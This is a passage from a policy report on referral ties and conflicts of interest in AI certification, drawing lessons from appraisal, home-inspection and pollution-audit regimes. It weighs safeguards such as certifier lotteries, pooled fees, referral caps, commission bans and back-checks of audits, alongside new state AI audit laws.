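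Independent appraisers feared that they would have to work for appraisal management companies, which lenders use to find appraisers and order valuations. An appraiser who no longer depended on one broker might instead depend on one management company. That company may care less whether a particular loan goes through, but it may still press for low fees and fast work. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Appraisal Code Being Used as ‘Scapegoat’ for Industry’s Numerous Problems* (2009) reported that experts blamed the code for only some of the trouble, and also blamed weak enforcement and the lack of regulation of management companies.

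### Banning the recommendation itself

Home inspectors look for defects before a buyer commits to a house, and estate agents often recommend them. In a 2005 survey by ASHI, an American association of home inspectors, more than half of the respondents got between 61% and 80% of their business through estate agents' referrals. Corsetto (2006), in *Realtorcentric*, a column for the association, warned colleagues that when inspectors create obstacles to a sale, "the referral source dries up." Corsetto thought the real conflict arose when inspectors softened the language of their reports to keep buyers calm.

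This is an unusually frank description of a referral tie from people who work under one, but it is 20 years old, and the survey covers only inspectors who answered. The survey does not show how many agents each inspector relied on, so the concentration of referrals is unknown. Corsetto also pointed out that a lenient inspection can lead to a lawsuit, and that some agents had begun to leave inspectors alone.

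In Massachusetts, only the buyer's own broker may directly recommend a particular home inspector, according to state guidance. Other estate agents may not. Every agent must give the buyer a fact sheet about inspections. The state also advises agents not to hand out an inspection company's literature or describe their own experience with an inspector, even if they don't recommend one.

The exception covers someone with mixed interests. A buyer's broker is supposed to act for the buyer, but usually gets paid only if the buyer completes the purchase. An inspector who finds serious problems could therefore still lose that broker's referrals. Hartwell's consultant is in a similar position, because she works for Hartwell but also wants it to pass.

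The rule also leaves buyers with less help choosing an inspector. They can look up licensed inspectors on a state website, but the list has no phone numbers or business names, because the state licenses individuals, not companies. A buyer who knows nobody in the trade may end up choosing by price or advertising, neither of which is a good guide to who will look hardest for defects.

Massachusetts shows that a state can ban many recommendations, but the state's guidance contains no evidence on whether inspections became more thorough. To test whether the ban made inspectors stricter, a researcher could compare the defects that inspectors reported in similar houses on either side of the state border, or compare inspectors recommended by buyers' brokers with those buyers found on their own. Later repair bills would help show whether an inspector had missed something.

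### What would be different in AI

In all three cases, someone who benefited from an easy assessment lost some influence over who carried it out. Only Gujarat took the choice away from anyone with a stake in the result, by assigning auditors by lottery, and it has the strongest evidence of improvement. But its auditors also faced back-checks and earned more for accuracy, so the improvement can't be attributed to the lottery alone.

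None of the cases directly tests ties like the one between Hartwell's consultant and its certifier. In Gujarat, as far as Duflo and colleagues describe, the plants chose their own auditors. A lottery would take the choice away from a consultant as effectively as from a plant, and the consultant could still help the client prepare.

Gujarat's regulator could also impose an auditor because the law required the audit. Even so, 26% to 36% of the plants in each group submitted no report in a given year. Some had closed or said they were exempt, but others seem to have chosen to risk a penalty. An ISO 42001 certificate is usually voluntary. If a lottery gave Hartwell a strict certifier, it could seek a different certificate or do without one, unless its insurer insisted.

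Engineers could back-check a pollution reading by repeating it within days, using the same method. A back-check of a management-system audit may only add a second opinion, so paying AI certifiers for agreeing with the back-checker could teach them to guess what that person would write.

Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is costly, as it probably would be for an AI certifier. But a longer assignment would bring back some of the familiarity that rotation is meant to prevent, with the client and with the implementer that maintains the client's system.

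## Which safeguards could AI certification adopt, and at what cost?

No regulator controls AI certificates the way Gujarat's regulator controls pollution audits, so most safeguards would have to come from someone else. A scheme owner such as AIUC can refuse to issue a certificate, an accreditation body can refuse to recognise a certifier, and a large customer can refuse to buy. Regulators can act where the law requires an audit, as Illinois law will for the largest AI developers from 2028.

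### A lottery for certifiers

Under a lottery, Hartwell would apply to the scheme owner instead of a certifier. The owner would randomly pick a certifier that understands insurance software, can start within, say, 60 days, and has no ties to Hartwell or its consultant. No certifier would win clients by pleasing the consultant, so referral ties would lose their value whether or not they involved payment.

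The lottery might pick a certifier with the wrong skills. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of nine auditing regimes for high-risk industries in the United States, suggests appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise. A scheme could draw at random from the qualified firms. The categories of expertise would have to stay fairly broad so that each had more than one eligible certifier.

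Companies would probably also want the right to reject a name. Suppose four certifiers qualify and one is the consultant's favourite, so a random draw picks it 25% of the time. If Hartwell may reject one name without giving a reason, it can turn down any of the others and have a second name drawn from the remaining three, which raises the favourite's chance to 50%. A scheme should therefore accept objections only with evidence, such as a conflict of interest, and keep the result for a year so that Hartwell can't withdraw and reapply to get a new draw.

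Hartwell could still move to a scheme without a lottery, and an accreditation body that imposed a lottery might lose certifiers to a rival body. A voluntary lottery would last only if buyers preferred certificates issued under it.

The assigning body could also be captured. A scheme owner that earns money from every certificate has a reason to fill the pool with lenient certifiers. Even if it published each draw and the list of eligible firms, outsiders would struggle to tell whether those firms were too lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an oversight body in frontier AI have varied funding and a board with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The same protections would suit a body that assigns certifiers.

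The insurer that wants to buy Hartwell's agent could choose the certifier itself, which would avoid the need for a new institution. This would work well for one large customer, but ten customers might choose ten different certifiers and leave Hartwell with ten audits, so they would have to agree on a single certifier.

### Who would pay?

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor, including a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers or business customers. They don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well each works.

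In a pool, every applicant would pay the scheme owner a standard fee, and the owner would pay the certifiers. Hartwell could not bargain the price down, and a software seller could not cut the audit fee to make a package cheaper. But a pool can break a referral tie only if someone other than the consultant chooses the certifier. Otherwise she would still decide who received the pool's money, and the certifier would have as much reason to please her as before. Companies could also get around the pool by buying training or other services from the certifier, so the scheme would have to restrict those sales.

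A levy would charge companies according to their size, whether or not they had an audit that year. It seems best suited to frontier developers, which are few and rich. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a basic frontier audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. It would take a few weeks to a few months and rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors. A more thorough audit, based mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves, might cost $1 million or more, and continuous monitoring could cost several million dollars a year. The Illinois audit requirement covers developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so $600,000 would be at most 0.12% of a covered developer's revenue. Cost is therefore a weak argument against a levy on these companies, though they could still weaken the audits by lobbying for low payments to auditors.

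Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer may also lose customers to a rival that accepts an easier audit, and it has little reason to look for harms that nobody will claim for. An insurer that pays for audits should therefore bear a substantial share of the losses, especially if, like AIUC, it also sells the certificate. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at AIUC, think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the much less certain risks of developing frontier models.

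Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), also proposes government or pooled funding so that evaluators can stay financially independent of any one developer. Each developer would still engage its own evaluator, however, so an evaluator could lose work by being too critical even if a pool paid the bill.

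### What legislators have chosen

Illinois was the first U.S. state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

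Illinois requires the auditor's report to list any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work, but the developer chooses the auditor. The state also charges developers a levy, which funds the administration of the law (Cooley, 2026). It therefore already has a way to collect money from the whole industry, and could in principle use it to pay for audits.

California's SB 813 lost its proposed protection from lawsuits, but a rewritten version became law in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. By 2028, a state agency must develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations. These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. They must report once a year any change in funding that bears on their independence. The law does not require any company to use a verification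 organisation.

A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with California law. Most ISO 42001 certificates are voluntary, so they will probably fall outside this requirement. The law bars auditors from assessing their own work and from taking an audit if they have any relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It doesn't mention referral fees, but this wording could cover an auditor that depends on one implementer, even if the implementer has no stake in the audited company.

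Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, a federal centre would license verification organisations and set their conflict-of-interest rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain one of these organisations twice a year. The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) also proposes third-party verification for large developers. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a feasibility study of such a system, due by 1 November 2026.

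Neither Illinois nor California assigns auditors or pools their fees, and the federal draft has developers hire their own auditors. ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 also let the company choose, and no American scheme for certifying AI appears to have adopted either safeguard. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, but the laws that Illinois and California passed that year keep that arrangement.

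### A cap on referrals

Other industries often treat an auditor's dependence on a client as serious once that client provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client, but they doubt that these thresholds would work. An auditor would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, and there may not be enough frontier developers. The limit might have to be higher, or auditors might have to take on other work as well.

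A limit on income from one client would not affect the certifier in the earlier worked example, because each of its 200 clients brings in only 0.5% of its income. A useful cap would count all the clients that one implementer introduced. At 15%, the certifier could take 30 clients from its main implementer instead of 120. By the earlier formula, honesty would then pay if the chance of discovery was above

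(0.5 + 0.05 × 29) / 200 ≈ 1%,

compared with 3.2% before. Rechecking one certificate in 50 and spotting 60% of softened verdicts gives a 1.2% chance of discovery, which was far too low without the cap but would be just enough with it.

An accreditation body could enforce the cap by inspecting certifiers' client lists. It would also need to ask the clients which implementer, if any, referred them, because a certifier over the cap might record referred clients as unreferred. It would have to count implementers with the same owner as one. A new certifier might need a few years' grace, since it could exceed the cap with its second client.

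The implementer would have to spread its 120 clients over at least four certifiers of this size. It could still send the most lenient certifier as many clients as the limit allows, but the accreditation body could compare how several certifiers judged clients that the same implementer had prepared.

California could introduce a cap without a new law, because AB 1405 lets the state agency adopt further independence standards. But licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting those standards, so the cap would not bind the accounting firms that do much of this work.

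### A ban on commissions and packages

ISO's rules seem to forbid accredited certifiers from taking part in bundled sales, but the rules allow commissions. Accreditation bodies could push for a ban on payments in both directions, and the AICPA could do the same for accountants. A ban would be the cheapest safeguard to introduce. Hartwell's consultant might charge more for her advice to make up for the lost commission, but Hartwell would at least see the cost.

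A ban on referral payments would remove a consultant's reason to recommend whichever certifier pays the most. It would not cover unpaid referrals, and firms could disguise payments as software subscriptions, sponsorship or training fees. An accreditation body could look for disguised payments by asking whether the certifier would have bought the same service from a firm that sent it no clients. Where consulting and certification are sold as a package, the rule could require separate contracts and prices, with the certifier setting its own fee and number of audit days. The consultant and certifier could still informally agree on an easy audit, so the ban would also need checks on the audits themselves.

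### Rerunning the tests

Model evaluations are easier to back-check than management systems, as long as the model hasn't changed. If the certifier records the exact version, its settings and its safeguards, and keeps the test materials, a second assessor can run the same tests weeks later. Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to state such conditions anyway, and to become invalid when an important one changes, though they acknowledge there is no consensus on how large a change should count.

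AI models can answer the same question differently each time, so the second assessor should compare failure rates rather than individual answers. Suppose the certifier reports that 20 of 1,000 attacks on Hartwell's agent succeeded, and the back-check finds that 50 of 1,000 did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons, but a back-check result of 25 would be unremarkable.

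Hartwell could evade the check by submitting a safer version than the one it sells, so the assessor should also test the agent that customers use. Hartwell could also train the agent to resist the known attacks, so some of the attacks should be new. If Hartwell built the agent on another company's model, the supplier could withdraw that model before the back-check. To guard against this, the scheme would have to rerun the tests quickly or get the supplier to keep the old version available.

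The scheme owner or accreditation body should choose the second assessor at random and include clients who failed among those reassessed. Certifiers that take turns checking each other might learn to be lenient, so universities would be a better choice, as they were in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics to do audit work.

The cost of back-checks for a company like Hartwell would be modest. In the earlier example, a careful certifier charged $6,000 for a five-day audit. Suppose a back-check costs $2,000, made up of two days' work at $800 a day and $400 for travel and administration. Checking one audit in five would add $400 to the average cost of a certificate, or about 7%. Repeating one audit in five in full, at $6,000 each, would add $1,200, or 20%.

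If the shorter check spotted 60% of softened verdicts, a certifier would face a 12% chance of being caught each time it softened one. That is well above the 3.2% needed to keep even the heavily dependent certifier honest. A 12% chance would be enough to deter softening as long as being caught cost the certifier more than about $270,000, so the accreditation body would not have to put the certifier out of business.

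Frontier audits cost much more to repeat. Having a second auditor fully repeat one in five basic audits would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost of an audit. Repeating only a quarter of the work in those audits would add $15,000 to $30,000. But with only a handful of developers, one in five could mean a single back-check a year, so it might make more sense to recheck a small part of every audit.

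### Publishing who fails

An accreditation body could publish how often each certifier failed clients from each implementer. This would not end the referral tie, but it would let Hartwell's insurer see whether Hartwell's certifier had ever failed a client that came through a particular consultant.

Publishing a certifier's pass rate on its own could do harm, because implementers and their clients could use it to find the easiest certifier. The accreditation body should therefore publish it alongside the back-check results, especially the share of unfit clients that each certifier caught, so that readers can see a lenient certifier's mistakes as well as its high pass rate.

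Certifiers might also keep their failure rates looking normal by failing a few hopeless cases, or hide failures by letting clients withdraw before the verdict. To include those who withdraw, the accreditation body should count clients from the day they sign the contract. A certifier that fails 10% of its clients on average would still pass 20 in a row about 12% of the time, so the figures for most pairs of firms would mean little without several years of data.

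### Are there enough people to do it?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated organisations have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. In January 2026 they put Apollo Research at about 15 to 20 staff and METR at 21 to 50. A lottery among so few organisations would often pick one that was busy or lacked the right expertise, and could do little to keep developers and evaluators apart.

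NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. The group has an interest in opposing regulation, but Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, also say there are no universally accepted criteria. Illinois left about 18 months between signing the law and requiring audits. That is enough time to check whether developers follow their own published policies, but probably not to settle how safe a model should be.

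Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical evaluations, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could handle governance and security audits, as well as tests that need only ordinary access. Public money and industry fees would fund the system. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under a strong supervisor, because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, staff and speed.

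A public evaluator has no clients to lose, so it has no referral ties, though politicians could pressure it. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. They describe how other industries divide the work, but they did not measure how effective the nine regimes were, so their study can't establish which division produces the best audits. Public testing seems most worth its cost for frontier models, where the possible harm is greatest and private evaluators depend on very few companies.

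The shortage is less severe for companies like Hartwell, since many certifiers already offer ISO 42001 audits. If an audit takes five days and a back-check takes two, back-checking one audit in five would add only 8% to the auditors' work. It need not cause delays, because Hartwell could receive its certificate first and lose it if the back-check found a serious problem. A lottery might take longer. When American lenders had to stop letting brokers choose appraisers, many estate agents complained of longer waits.

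Small companies may find registration more expensive than back-checks. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 200 auditors shared that cost equally, each would pay $25,000 to $50,000. An auditor with ten clients would have to charge each of them an extra $2,500 to $5,000. Fees based on an auditor's revenue would be fairer to small auditors and their clients.

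### What a buyer can ask today

A buyer can put these questions to any company that shows an AI certificate:

1. What did the certifier examine? Ask for the name and version of the system, and what has changed since. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN told Fathom that the industry often lacks "a clean description of the target of evaluation".

2. Who suggested the certifier? Hartwell should know whether its consultant did, and whether it paid one price for preparation and audit. It may have to ask whether the two firms pay each other.

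3. How many of the certifier's clients come from that consultant or software seller? Hartwell won't know, but it can ask the certifier. If the certifier won't answer, that doesn't prove anything, though a buyer may reasonably want more evidence.

4. Who did the audit, and how many days did they spend on it? Shea Brown of BABL AI warned Fathom that auditors' LinkedIn profiles can "sound amazing" even if they have never done this kind of work. Ask what similar systems they have assessed.

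5. What did they find wrong? Ask for the full report, including the tests, the failures and the evidence that Hartwell fixed them. A report with no findings may mean that Hartwell was well prepared, so ask what its consultant had already found and fixed.

6. Could the company or anyone else change the report or stop its publication? This matters most for model evaluations, where the developer may control what outsiders see.

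7. Does the accreditation body confirm that the certificate is valid and within the certifier's accreditation? The buyer should check this directly and not rely on a logo.

8. May we choose someone to repeat part of the assessment? For an important purchase, the buyer could pay for two days of work by an assessor with no ties to Hartwell, its consultant or its certifier. At the prices in the earlier example, that would cost about $2,000.
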